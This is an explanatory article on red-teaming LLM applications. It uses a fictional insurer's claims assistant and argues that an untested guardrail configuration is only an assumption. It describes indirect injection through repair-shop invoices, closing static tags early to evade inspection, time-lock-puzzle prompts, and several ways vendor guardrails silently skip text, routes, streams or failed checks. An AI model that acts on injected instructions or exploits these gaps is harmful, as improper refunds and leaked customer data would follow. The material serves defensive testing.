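# Scheduled red-teaming of LLM applications, and why an untested guardrail configuration is an assumption

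## What are the guardrails of an LLM application, and what does it mean to red-team one?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A company that offers one to customers builds an LLM application around it, adding instructions, data sources, functions that the model can call, and checks called guardrails. Each guardrail runs outside the model, inspects text or actions as they pass through the application, and can block, change or flag what it finds. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system, with permission, to find out how it fails. To red-team an LLM application, a team acts as a hostile customer, or as a stranger who has slipped a document into the company's files, and records what the application does.

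An imaginary insurer has a claims assistant that chats with customers on its website. The assistant looks up answers in a knowledge base of 4,000 documents, from policy terms to invoices that repair shops have sent in. It also has three tools, which are functions the model can call. One looks up a claim, one sends an email, and one issues a refund of up to 200 euros. The insurer has one filter on what customers type and another on what the assistant answers, but none on the steps in between.

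### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer writes that the insurer has charged the excess on a broken window twice and asks for one payment back. The message goes to the input filter first. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a page documenting AWS's filter service, describes a typical order of events. The service checks the message against all the configured policies in parallel. If any policy matches, the user gets a preset refusal and the service discards the call to the model.

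This message is harmless and passes. The application now searches the 4,000 documents, picks the few passages that best match the question, and joins them to the customer's message and the system prompt. The system prompt holds the insurer's standing instructions on who the assistant is, which refunds it may give, and what it must not discuss. The model receives all of this as one run of text, which causes much of the trouble. Microsoft's red team has attacked more than 100 AI products. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) note that language models often struggle to tell system-level instructions from user data.

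The model can then answer or call a tool. A tool call is text in a fixed format that gives the name of a function and its arguments, here a claim number. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model takes another turn. So the assistant looks up the claim, finds the double charge, issues the refund, emails a confirmation, and only then writes its reply. The output filter checks the reply and then lets it through, replaces it with a preset message, or masks parts of it, such as a bank account number.

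The system prompt may tell the model to refund only customers whom the insurer has overcharged, but this rule is not a guardrail, because the model reads it along with the rest of its input and may not follow it. A guardrail would be separate code that compares the refund with the payment records before any money moves.

### Where guardrails sit and what one can set

*Guardrail Types*, from the documentation for NVIDIA's guardrail library, sorts guardrails (which NVIDIA calls rails) by the stage at which they act. The last column applies these categories to the claims assistant.

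| Stage | What passes through | NVIDIA's name | Claims assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | The customer's message | Input rail | One filter |
| Retrieval | Passages from the knowledge base | Retrieval rail | Nothing |
| Conversation | The course of the chat over several turns | Dialog rail | Nothing |
| Tool call | Function name and arguments | Execution rail | Nothing |
| Tool result | Claim record, payment status | Execution rail | Nothing |
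| Output | The reply | Output rail | One filter |

NVIDIA describes input and output rails as the most common, so the insurer's arrangement is ordinary, but it is thin protection for an application that can send email and pay out money. An agent is an application whose model takes actions. Microsoft's guided set-up on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, starts with questions about an agent's users, data and tools, then places controls on tool calls and tool responses as well as on input and output.

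Guardrails work in different ways. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes word filters, which look for exact matches, classifiers for hate, violence or prompt attacks, and checks that compare an answer with the retrieved source or with a set of logical rules. A word filter follows its list exactly, whereas a classifier estimates, so it sometimes flags acceptable text and sometimes misses harmful text.

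Whatever the mechanism, somebody has to configure it, and four settings matter most.

A guardrail's scope determines which text it inspects and on which routes through the application. The guardrail does not run on routes outside that scope. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* describes a file in which the developer lists the checks to run at each stage. AWS also lets a developer mark only part of a prompt for inspection, such as the user's words without the search results.

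The threshold sets how bad something must look before the guardrail reacts. Microsoft offers three levels for violent or hateful content. "Low" flags content of low severity and everything above it, while "High" flags only the most severe. "Low" is therefore the strictest setting, although Microsoft's table labels it the least restrictive. Other products use a number. NVIDIA's sample file sets the threshold for one jailbreak detector to 1845.65, on a scale of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Few people could tell from that number what the detector will stop.

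When a guardrail finds a match, it can block the text, mask part of it, or only attach a note. LiteLLM's *Microsoft Purview Guardrail* describes a connection between an LLM gateway and Microsoft's data-protection rules. In logging-only mode, the guardrail sends prompts and answers to an audit log and never blocks a request.

The last setting determines what happens when a filter fails. Filters often run on someone else's server and sometimes time out. A guardrail that fails open lets the request through unchecked, and one that fails closed stops it. The guardrail code from Pydantic, which makes tools for Python programmers, fails closed when a check crashes. The insurer has to choose between turning customers away during an outage and serving them without the filter.

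### Jailbreaks, injections and two rates

People use the names of these attacks loosely. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of security risks, once treated direct prompt injection and jailbreaking as the same thing, in its *LLM01*. Its later *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* makes jailbreaking one form of prompt injection, in which the attacker's input causes the model to disregard its safety protocols entirely. A direct prompt injection is any input from the user that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. An indirect prompt injection arrives in content that the application reads, such as a document, a web page or a tool result.

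A customer who types a message designed to get an undeserved refund from the claims assistant is attempting a direct injection. A repair shop that hides instructions in an invoice is attempting an indirect one, which starts to work when another customer asks an innocent question and the application retrieves that invoice. The input filter checks the question and finds nothing wrong with it. Microsoft sells a detector for both kinds of attack. It looks for user attacks in the user's input, and for document attacks in both the input and tool responses.

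Prompt injection topped OWASP's August 2026 list of risks for the third edition in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. As the title indicates, the ranking reflects practitioners' fears more than a long record of damage.

Two rates measure how an application holds up:

- Attack success rate = attacks that reach their goal ÷ attacks attempted
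- False-positive rate = harmless inputs that a guardrail blocks or flags ÷ harmless inputs it inspects

If a team makes 400 attempts on the claims assistant and 12 end in an improper refund or a leaked record, the attack success rate is 3%. If the input filter blocks 150 of 10,000 ordinary messages from customers, its false-positive rate is 1.5%. Neither rate means much alone, because a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero and a false-positive rate of 100%.

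The attack success rate measures how often attacks succeed against the whole application, which is different from how often a filter misses them. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) uses the standard term false negative for a real attack that a detector lets through. Such an attack can still fail if the model doesn't act on it or the refund tool rejects the amount.

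A success rate also depends on choices made before the first attack. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define what the rate estimates by three things: the criteria for success, the spread of goals that attackers pursue, and the conditions under which they work, such as their resources and knowledge. Changing any of these changes what the rate measures. The result also depends on the person or program that judges each attempt. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated evaluators the same 520 answers from one model. The success rate was 1.9% under one evaluator, 7.7% under another, and 5.0% under a human annotator. The evaluators had to decide whether a text was harmful, which is a matter of degree. Much of what can go wrong at the insurer is easier to judge, since payment records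 show whether a refund was made.

### Red-teaming and its neighbours

Red-teaming began in the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces it to the Prussian army's war games in the early 19th century, then to simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government during the Cold War. It credits a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth, founded after intelligence failures in Iraq, with turning the practice into a teachable method. Computer security adopted the idea, and by the time of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a red team meant experts who deliberately attack their own organisation's systems and practices, sometimes against a blue team that responds. Red-teaming of language models followed in 2022 with two studies that *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) summarises. In one, Ganguli and colleagues had people attack models on a large scale. In the other, Perez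 and colleagues used one language model to write test questions for a chatbot, which gave tens of thousands of offensive replies.

A benchmark scores models on a fixed set of inputs, which makes them easy to compare. But as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, it measures kinds of harm that somebody has already defined, whereas a red team can discover new ones. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* adds that a developer can patch a model against published prompts, so although a low score reveals a weakness, a perfect score does not establish security. It also denies that the purpose of red-teaming is to quantify security, since a single failure is enough to show that the failure is possible. Promptfoo's *LLM red teaming*, the guide to an automated testing tool, takes nearly the opposite view and presents a quantitative measure of risk as the main benefit. A team that tests on a schedule has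 to look for new failures and also repeat old attacks often enough to notice when their success rate changes.

Penetration testing of ordinary software looks for flaws in code and configuration. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that such flaws are usually reproducible and easy to grade, while a prompt that draws a bad answer from a model today may not do so on the next try. Penetration testing and AI red-teaming still overlap. In one of Microsoft's cases, the vulnerability was not in the model but in an outdated video-processing component, which let an attacker reach internal resources with a crafted file. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues for treating AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of the older security practice, partly so that testers do not skip the components that contain no AI. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed cases and literature,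 found large questions open about what AI red-teaming means, and warned that offering it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

Live monitoring examines real traffic. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) argues that testing is necessary but insufficient, because red-teaming always lags behind attacks that emerge only in operation. Monitoring also needs testing, because it detects an attack only after someone has launched it, which for the insurer may be after the refund has gone out.

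### Why a test of the bare model is not a test of the application

The supplier of the insurer's model has presumably tested it, but the model on its own cannot issue refunds and has no invoices to read. Promptfoo lists indirect injection, leaks from retrieved documents and misuse of tools among the weaknesses that exist only after a developer connects the model to something. Chouldechova and colleagues count the system prompt as part of the target's configuration, so two applications with the same model and different instructions are two targets. In Microsoft's experience, attacks that work on a model may fail against the finished product, and a tester who ignores input filters and databases will miss holes that an attacker can use.

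Experiments support this for documents. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, Wikipedia articles that included the answer, articles on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless articles. Every model gave unsafe responses most often when the documents contained the answer. All five were safest with random articles, so extra length alone does not explain the increase in unsafe responses. The models' safety ranking also changed. Qwen-2.5-7B was third safest without documents but least safe with relevant ones, whether or not they contained the answer. A team that chose it over the two lower-ranked models based on the test without documents would have picked the least safe of the three for use with relevant documents.

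A supplier's tests of the bare model still have some value when choosing a model. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), an earlier study of retrieval, found that the safest model without documents will probably be the safest with them. It also found that a model given documents repeats many of its unsafe answers and adds new ones. But both studies measured harmful answers from the model, so their results don't show how well the insurer's two filters would catch them.

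*Mind the Gap* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on a single open model, GPT-OSS-20B, first alone and then inside a six-agent, tool-using assistant that analyses a shop's sales. An attacking model that revised its prompt after each attempt got the bare model to comply with 15 of 38 harmful goals that it had refused when asked plainly. The researchers replayed those 15 successful prompts at 29 points in the assistant's work, and the success rate ranged from 13% to 87% depending on the point. They also retried 15 of the failed goals inside the assistant, this time letting the attacker use the surrounding conversation. These attacks succeeded on average 46% of the time at steps that ended in a tool call and 37% elsewhere. Part of that gain may come from extra effort, since the attacker had five rounds instead of four and 29 places to try, but extra effort is harder to credit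 for the differences between points within the same assistant.

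## Why should an untested guardrail configuration be treated as an assumption?

The settings page for the insurer's claims assistant shows that the input filter is on, but not whether it blocks prompt injection. Someone who sees that setting could easily write in a risk report that the guardrail blocks prompt injection, even if nobody has tested it.

That sentence is a claim about what happens when a hostile customer writes to this assistant, so the evidence has to come from this assistant, with its own model, documents, tools and filter settings. The settings page shows what somebody wanted the filter to do, but not whether customers' messages reach the filter or what happens to them there. A vendor's test score is at least a measurement, but the vendor took it on other traffic, using settings it chose. AWS advertises that its safeguards help customers block "up to 88%" of harmful multimodal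 content. Even if accurate, that figure is a maximum for text and images that somebody else collected, and the insurer cannot use it to work out how many bogus refund requests its own filter would stop. Until someone attacks the assistant and records the outcome, the insurer is assuming that the guardrail works.

Sergey (2026), in *You have AI guardrails. Red teaming is how you know they're working*, sums this up with the slogan that a defence nobody has tested against an adaptive adversary, one who adjusts to what the filter does, "is an assumption, not a security strategy". Sergey writes for Adversa, which sells red-teaming, but the argument above does not rely on Adversa's figures. Testing against an adaptive adversary is a demanding standard, and an insurer that has never sent its filter anything it should block does not even know whether the filter is running.

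### Claims and evidence in an assurance case

Safety engineers have a standard way to set out such reasoning, called an assurance case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will work as intended in a particular use and setting. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a notation for drawing this argument as a diagram. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six core elements. The examples in the last column apply them to the claims assistant.

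| Element | What it holds | Claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The assistant pays no refund that the customer is not owed |
| Strategy | How smaller claims support a larger one | Argue separately for each route by which instructions reach the model |
| Context | The scope of the claim | Website chat, refunds of up to 200 euros |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | Results of the March injection test |
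| Assumption | An "intentionally unsubstantiated statement" | The input filter runs on every customer message |
| Justification | The reason for a choice | Refunds come first because they are how the assistant can lose money |

In the diagram, an assumption is an oval marked with an A and a solution is a circle, so readers can see which parts of the argument rest on evidence and which someone has only asserted. An assumption attached to a goal also applies to the whole argument beneath it. If the insurer's filter does not run on every message, the refund claim is no longer supported, however good the other evidence in the diagram is.

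Suppose the insurer now sends 40 injection attempts through the website chat and the filter blocks them all. The insurer can turn the oval in the diagram into a goal and add a solution below it that cites the results. But the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group recommends that the goal directly above a piece of evidence assert exactly what that evidence shows. Here that would be "the filter blocked 40 out of 40 attempts in website chat on 3 March", which is much narrower than "the filter blocks prompt injection". To get from the narrow claim to the broad one, the insurer still has to assume that the 40 attempts resemble what attackers will send and that nobody has changed the filter since. Each assumption goes in its own oval. The test has replaced a large assumption with evidence and two smaller assumptions, which the team can examine in turn.

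GSN also has a symbol for undeveloped goals, a hollow diamond placed under the goal to show that the author has left out its supporting argument for now. The diamond suits an untested guardrail in a product that is still being designed. Once the claims assistant is serving customers, the oval is more accurate because it shows that the insurer is relying on the claim every day.

### What a configuration scanner can confirm

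Security teams can check guardrails automatically with scanners that compare an account's cloud settings with a rule. Prowler's *Configure Prompt Attack Filter with the highest strength for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* requires the prompt-attack filter's strength to be "HIGH" in Bedrock, AWS's platform for building on language models. The rule in Datadog's *Bedrock Agent Guardrails should have the Prompt Attack filter enabled* is stricter. For every alias (a name that points to one fixed version of an agent), it requires that version to have a guardrail that blocks prompt attacks at high sensitivity in both text and images.

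The difference matters because strength and action are separate settings, as AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains. A filter set to high strength can still have the action "Detect (no action)", which reports attacks but lets them through. Going by the descriptions, such a filter would pass Prowler's rule and fail Datadog's. A manual check can also miss a problem, because Trend Micro's audit instructions check the strength in a guardrail's working draft, and the live application may use a different version.

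Neither scanner rule sends the filter a prompt, so neither can confirm that the filter triggers. On some Bedrock calls, for instance, the prompt-attack filter does nothing at any strength setting unless the developer has tagged the user's input.

In a guide quoted by the IT Law Wiki, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines examination as inspecting or reviewing a thing, and testing as exercising it to compare actual with expected behaviour. Reading a settings page is examination by that definition. Another NIST publication, though, counts automated checks as tests when they compare a desired with an actual "state (or behavior)", so a scanner does test the guardrail's state. Testing its behaviour requires a known-positive check, which means sending content that the guardrail must block and seeing whether the refusal comes back.

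When NIST announced a draft of its guide to assessing security controls, it asked whether controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. A scanner helps with correct implementation and is worth running for that alone, since it will detect if a colleague turns the filter down. A known-positive check tests whether the filter operates, and an attack on the whole assistant tests whether the filter prevents improper refunds.

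### How much a single check is worth

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of what the insurer gains from one check. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that before any test, the team sees a 20% chance that the filter is "broken", meaning that it does not run as intended on the website chat. Suppose also that a known-positive check catches 95% of breakages and that a working filter always passes.

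Picture 1,000 companies in this position. The filter is broken at 200 of them, and the check exposes 190 of those and misses 10. The other 800 pass because their filters work. So 810 companies see a pass, and 10 of them have a broken filter:

P(broken | pass) = (0.20 × 0.05) ÷ (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 1.2%

One passed check has lowered the chance that the filter is broken from one in five to about one in eighty. The check also had a 19% chance of finding a fault, which the team could then have repaired.

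The answer depends on both inputs. The table below adds a weaker check that catches 30% of breakages, as a scanner might if most faults were outside the settings it reads.

| Chance of breakage before the check | After passing a check that catches 95% | After passing a check that catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 14.9% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 41.2% |

A team that starts with a 20% estimate that its guardrail is faulty learns very little from passing the weaker check, even though its dashboard is green. If the check is good, the starting estimate matters less, because an optimist who starts at 5% and a pessimist who starts at 50% both end up below 5% after a pass.

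Repeating the same check that afternoon would cut the remaining 1.2% by another factor of twenty only if the second run missed breakages independently of the first. A check that missed a fault once, perhaps because it never used the affected route, will probably miss it again, so a different kind of check does more good. The 1.2% is the chance that the filter is broken in the sense defined above, not the chance that an attack succeeds, since even a working filter misses some attacks.

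### "The vendor has already tested it"

The vendor has tested a component, but how that component behaves at the insurer depends on things the vendor does not control, as vendors acknowledge in their own documentation. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on eight languages, and warns that quality may vary in others. Dutch and Polish are not among the eight, so an insurer with customers in Rotterdam or Kraków has little evidence of how well the filters will work for them. In all cases, Microsoft tells customers to do their own testing. AWS automatically updates the models behind its guardrails, so the version now running may differ from the one AWS tested last year, even if the insurer has changed nothing. AWS recommends that customers continue to test.

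Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for vehicle software, uses "assumption of use" for a requirement that a component cannot fulfil itself and that the developer using it must fulfil instead. The duty to tag user input on Bedrock is a requirement of this kind. The developer's reliance on the supplier should also be recorded. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* suggests using an assumption to document how one system relies on another.

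A filter that performed well in the vendor's tests is more likely to work than one with no test record, and in the Bayesian example a good record would justify a starting figure below 20%. But the insurer can't determine from those results whether its own application calls the filter.

### "No guardrail can stop every prompt, so testing proves nothing"

This objection has a mathematical version. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to guardrails. Vassilev, who works at NIST, concludes in its June 2026 news release that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts, but the paper proves a narrower claim.

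The theorem concerns a checker C that takes a statement T and a candidate proof p and returns 1 only if T is true and p verifies it. For any such checker of truths about the prompts that a policy forbids, some true statement T has no proof that C accepts, meaning that C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

In the proof, T is the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a forbidden prompt and n a whole number. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to the front of one makes another. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each prints at most one prompt, so T is true of infinitely many prompts. Suppose the checker could verify T for some prompt. Then a program could go through all pairs of prompts and proofs, shortest first, until the checker accepted one, and then print that prompt. This program consists of fixed code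 and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits, so for large n the program is much shorter than n. Since it prints the prompt, this contradicts T, so the checker never verifies T for any prompt when n is large.

The unverifiable truth is about the length of computer programs, and a filter can block x without determining whether it is true. In fact, Vassilev defines the set from which x comes as the prompts that the policy classifies as unacceptable and blocks. Vassilev states right after the theorem that some prompts evade every policy, but this is an inference with no proof of its own. It needs at least one more premise, because a filter that refuses everything lets no attack through, and the proof never requires that harmless prompts pass. The version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length, is even weaker. There are then finitely many forbidden prompts,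 so for large enough n the statement T is false of all of them, and Vassilev counts the checker's failure to verify a falsehood as satisfying the theorem.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a result that comes closer to supporting the objection. They consider filters that must accept innocent prompts and that run much faster than the models they protect. Under a cryptographic assumption, they show that for some models no such filter can tell hostile prompts from innocent ones. The attacker hides the instruction in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a fixed amount of computation to open, so the model has time to open it but the filter does not. The researchers build the model for the proof and acknowledge that it may behave in a contrived way, so the theorem gives no miss rate for an ordinary product.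 They also note that output filters are trivial to construct where harm is easy to recognise. Undeserved refunds are such a case, because the payment records reveal them.

Neither result gives a reason to skip testing. A determined attacker can very likely find some prompt that gets past the insurer's filter. But the insurer can find out this week whether the filter runs on the website chat and stops these 40 attacks, because that claim covers only finitely many events. If no configuration is safe against everything, there is less reason to set up a guardrail once and then trust it. Vassilev advises keeping red teams searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails against what they find, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford.

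### "If everything is an assumption, nobody can ship"

A team can label a claim as an assumption and still act on it, so it doesn't have to test every setting before launch and risk never launching. *Goal Structuring Notation* has a symbol for assumptions because engineers keep building while some of their premises lack support. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. Its claim is only that a case for safe deployment will be possible once the controls are in place and the evidence exists. That is enough to decide whether to fund further work.

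The worry has some merit, because a register with 300 entries that nobody reads would be worse than none, since it would look like diligence. The insurer should list only the assumptions whose failure would change a decision, and begin with those that could cost the most. It can also break vague assumptions, such as "Our AI is secure", into parts small enough to test, as *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) recommends for safety claims in general.

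### Writing the assumption down

A simple table will do for a register. These are three possible entries for the claims assistant in December 2026:

| Assumption | Scope | Consequence if false | Owner | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input filter blocks typed instructions aimed at getting an undeserved refund | Website chat, English and Dutch, current settings | Improper refunds of up to 200 euros each | Head of the chat team | 15 January 2027 |
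| Text in a repair shop's invoice cannot make the assistant call a tool | All invoices in the knowledge base | Refunds and emails that no customer requested | Head of claims systems | 18 December 2026 |
| The output filter masks bank account numbers in everything the assistant sends | Chat replies and emails | Strangers receive customers' bank details | Data protection officer | 15 January 2027 |

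Each assumption is a full sentence that could be false, so the tester knows what to try. The scope lists the routes, languages and settings that the sentence covers, so that nobody applies a result from the website chat to a phone app. The owner is one person with the authority to order a test or switch off a tool. The consequence determines the order of work. The invoice entry has the earliest date because the insurer has no guardrail between its documents and its refund tool.

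On the expiry date, the owner must test the assumption, accept it in writing for another period, or narrow it. A test result needs an expiry date too, since models and settings change. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group has a procedure for narrowing. When the evidence for a claim is missing, the author works out what the available evidence does support, rewrites the claim to match, and then weakens every larger claim that depended on it. If the insurer has tested its filter only in English, the first entry must be limited to English, as must any assurance the board has received about refunds.

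Sometimes writing an entry is enough to show that the assumption is false. The third entry covers emails as well as chat replies, but the assistant sends email through a tool call, and the insurer's output filter checks only chat replies. The data protection officer can see the gap in a diagram of the application before anyone runs a test.

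## How can a guardrail be switched on and still inspect nothing?

The insurer's output filter is on, but it inspects nothing on one route, the emails the assistant sends. A guardrail that inspects nothing raises no alarms, and neither does a working one on a day without attacks, so the two look the same on a dashboard.

Vendors' manuals describe many such gaps. They fall into five types:

- Scope: the guardrail runs on the request but skips part of the text.
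- Route: the guardrail does not run on that path through the application.
- Timing: the guardrail checks the text after the user has already seen it.
- Action: the guardrail finds a match and lets it through.
- Error: the guardrail cannot finish its check, and the application carries on without it.

The manuals are good evidence that the gaps exist, since a vendor has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product. They don't show how many customers are affected.

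### Scope: text that the guardrail skips

Bedrock's prompt-attack filter needs tags around the user's words when an application calls InvokeModel or InvokeModelWithResponseStream. AWS explains that the filter has to distinguish the developer's instructions from an attacker's, which can have the same form. A developer's system prompt might tell the model that it is a polite banking assistant, and an attacker might tell it that it is a chemistry expert.

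Unlike the prompt-attack filter, the other filters check the whole prompt when it has no tags, according to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*. Suppose the insurer adds a nonsense word to its list of blocked words and types it into the chat. The word filter blocks the message, and the team concludes that the guardrail works, although the prompt-attack filter has not checked anything.

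Adding tags turns on the prompt-attack filter, but the guardrail then skips all text outside the tags. AWS presents this as a saving, because an application can leave search results from trusted sources untagged. The insurer's search results include invoices from repair shops. If the developer tags only the customer's question, no filter checks those invoices. The tags also need a suffix that changes with every request. AWS warns that if the suffix stays the same, a malicious user can close the tag early and put the rest of the message where the guardrail won't inspect it.

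Another call, Converse, has the opposite default. The guardrail evaluates all the messages unless the developer wraps some text in a `guardContent` block. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* says the guardrail then skips everything outside such blocks, but an example further down the page shows a word filter still checking text outside them. The two passages don't make clear which filters keep running, though a test would settle it in minutes. AWS does state clearly that the guardrail in a Converse call evaluates neither tool results nor the arguments of a tool call, so it checks neither the claim record nor the refund amount.

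Microsoft's detector for document attacks similarly depends on the developer. Microsoft explains that in the classic version of Foundry, the developer has to put a delimiter around each retrieved document and escape its special characters so that the safety system can parse it. If the insurer adds invoices to the prompt as plain text, the detector has no documents to check. By default, the checks on user messages cover only the latest message.

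Some companies send their model requests through an AI gateway, a server that relays them to the model provider and can run guardrails on the way. Gateways often let a developer limit guardrails to recent messages, which saves time and avoids blocking a conversation over an old message the model has already answered. But an agent may add several tool results and a user message in one request. A guardrail that checks only the last message then misses the new messages before it, according to TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview*.

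AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes an account-level setting called "Comprehensive", which applies a guardrail to everything in a model call, even if the caller forgot to tag it. AWS does not say there whether the setting also applies the prompt-attack filter to an untagged InvokeModel call, so a team that relies on the setting should test that case.

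### Route: paths without a guardrail

Klymok (2025), a Microsoft customer, asked for help in *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, posted on 5 December 2025. Klymok had built an agent on a GPT-4.1 deployment and applied a filter that should block at medium severity on both input and output. When Klymok tried to trigger every category, the agent answered as though there were no filter. A Microsoft support employee replied that the filter triggered only in the "Try it out" interface, not when an agent called the same model, and that Klymok's setup was probably fine.

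This is one support thread, and the reply is tentative about the cause. But a team that tested only in the test pane would have seen the filter work. Klymok had also followed the advice Microsoft's staff gave at the time. Three months earlier, Parashar (2025) had told another customer that customers cannot apply a filter to an agent and have to apply it to the model deployment behind the agent.

Microsoft has since added separate guardrails for agents, in preview. According to Microsoft, an agent's guardrail completely replaces the one on its model. So if the insurer puts a prompt-attack shield on the model and then gives the agent a custom guardrail without one, the agent has no shield. Some preview controls, such as the one that compares an answer with its sources, don't work on an agent even when its guardrail includes them. The system also doesn't cover agents that a company built elsewhere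 and only registered with Microsoft.

Gateways can have unguarded routes too. API7's AISIX gateway checks chat messages, tool arguments and much else, but according to API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, it runs no guardrails on its Files routes. It forwards an uploaded file unchanged, even if a guardrail would have refused the same text in a chat message. The usage record for the upload contains no warning, only empty fields where the guardrail evidence would be.

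Reorganising the models can also disconnect a guardrail. If a developer attaches a guardrail to model M and later puts M into a group G, which spreads requests over several models, requests sent directly to M still go through the guardrail. Requests sent to G skip it, even when G passes them on to M. Similarly, a wildcard guardrail on every model whose name begins with "openai/" stops covering GPT-4o once somebody creates a separate entry for that model.

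A guardrail can end up attached to nothing, for example when someone deletes the only model that used it. API7's *Guardrail Policy Behavior*, from a newer release, describes this as a valid configuration that inspects no traffic. The dashboard labels the guardrail "Not attached", and the gateway logs one warning. A guardrail created through the API also starts unattached, because attaching it is a separate step.

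### Timing: checks that come too late

Most chat products stream their replies, showing the words on the screen as the model produces them. An output filter works best on a complete reply, so the vendor has to decide what the user sees in the meantime.

Bedrock guardrails can scan a streamed reply in two modes. In synchronous mode, the default, the guardrail holds back each piece of the reply until it has scanned it. In asynchronous mode, the user gets each piece immediately while the scan runs in the background. If the scan finds something, the guardrail blocks later pieces, but the user has already read the earlier ones. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* adds that asynchronous mode does not support masking of sensitive information, so the insurer's filter for bank account numbers would mask nothing in that mode.

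TrueFoundry's gateway skips output guardrails when a request asks for streaming, and runs no guardrails on speech or realtime requests. MLflow's *Guardrails* describes the same gap for streamed replies. On Cloudflare's gateway, the outcome depends on which interface the application calls. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, last updated in August 2026, one interface evaluates a streamed reply and logs the result, but delivers the text regardless. The other waits for the whole reply and checks it before returning it in one piece.

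API7 holds back a streamed reply until the guardrail has cleared it, which is safer but slower. Its gateway stores a limited amount of text, 262,144 bytes by default on guardrails that expose the setting. It blocks longer replies unless the operator has chosen to release them unchecked. API7 doesn't record that release as a bypass, because the operator asked for it.

A developer usually turns on streaming with a single parameter in the application's request, to make the chat feel faster. The guardrail's settings don't change, so a scanner that reads them finds the same values as the day before.

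### Action: matches that go through

Bedrock's "Detect (no action)" setting has counterparts in most products. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* explains that Kong's gateway can pass traffic to AWS's guardrails and, if the operator turns on the option to continue on detection, the caller receives the normal response and the match is logged. API7 calls its version monitor mode, and TrueFoundry calls it Audit. Microsoft's prompt shields can annotate attacks instead of blocking them. In one of Microsoft's sample results, an attack is marked "true" for detected and "false" for filtered. Unless the insurer's code reads that result and acts on it, the attack continues to the model.

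Vendors recommend starting in monitor mode because a new classifier may block hundreds of ordinary customers, and a week of logs shows how many would be affected before anyone loses service. The risk is that nobody later switches on blocking. In *Rolling Out AI Gateway Guardrails*, an article for API7, Lin (2026) advises teams to decide in advance what would end the trial, such as a reviewed false-positive rate and measured delays on realistic traffic. Lin also warns against leaving a critical policy in monitor mode just because its dashboard shows activity. Someone who doesn't know that every detected attack went through can mistake a steady count of them for protection.

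By default, a guardrail can check requests but not responses, or the reverse. Kong's policy checks only input unless the operator changes a setting, so an insurer that installs it to keep one customer's bank account number out of replies to another gets no check on replies. MLflow's ready-made guardrail for personal data also checks requests by default, while its safety guardrail checks responses. Each default suits some purpose, but the insurer needs the personal-data guardrail to check responses.

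### Error: checks that never finish

The content filter in Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, fails open. If the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes without it. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* shows that the application still receives status code 200, which means success, along with the model's text and the usual reason for stopping. The only sign that filtering failed is an error object in the filter results with the message "The contents are not filtered", which Microsoft advises developers to check for. An application that reads only the text and the status code will treat an unfiltered answer as a filtered one.

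A slow filter, like an outage, can leave a guardrail switched on but inspecting nothing. DigitalOcean (2025) reported increased guardrail delays on its cloud service that December.

Products differ in what they do by default when a check fails to run. Mend's guardrail library lets the request continue if a check crashes. Mend's *Error handling* calls this "fail-safe", although a security engineer would call it failing open. The result records that execution failed, but the application has to look for that record. Cisco's DefenseClaw, which checks the tool calls of coding agents, allows a call with only a warning when its gateway is unreachable, according to Cisco's *Fail modes*. A separate setting makes it block the call instead. When an evaluation is missing on Cloudflare, the request is stopped if the operator has set at least one category to block, whereas a category set to flag lets it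 proceed.

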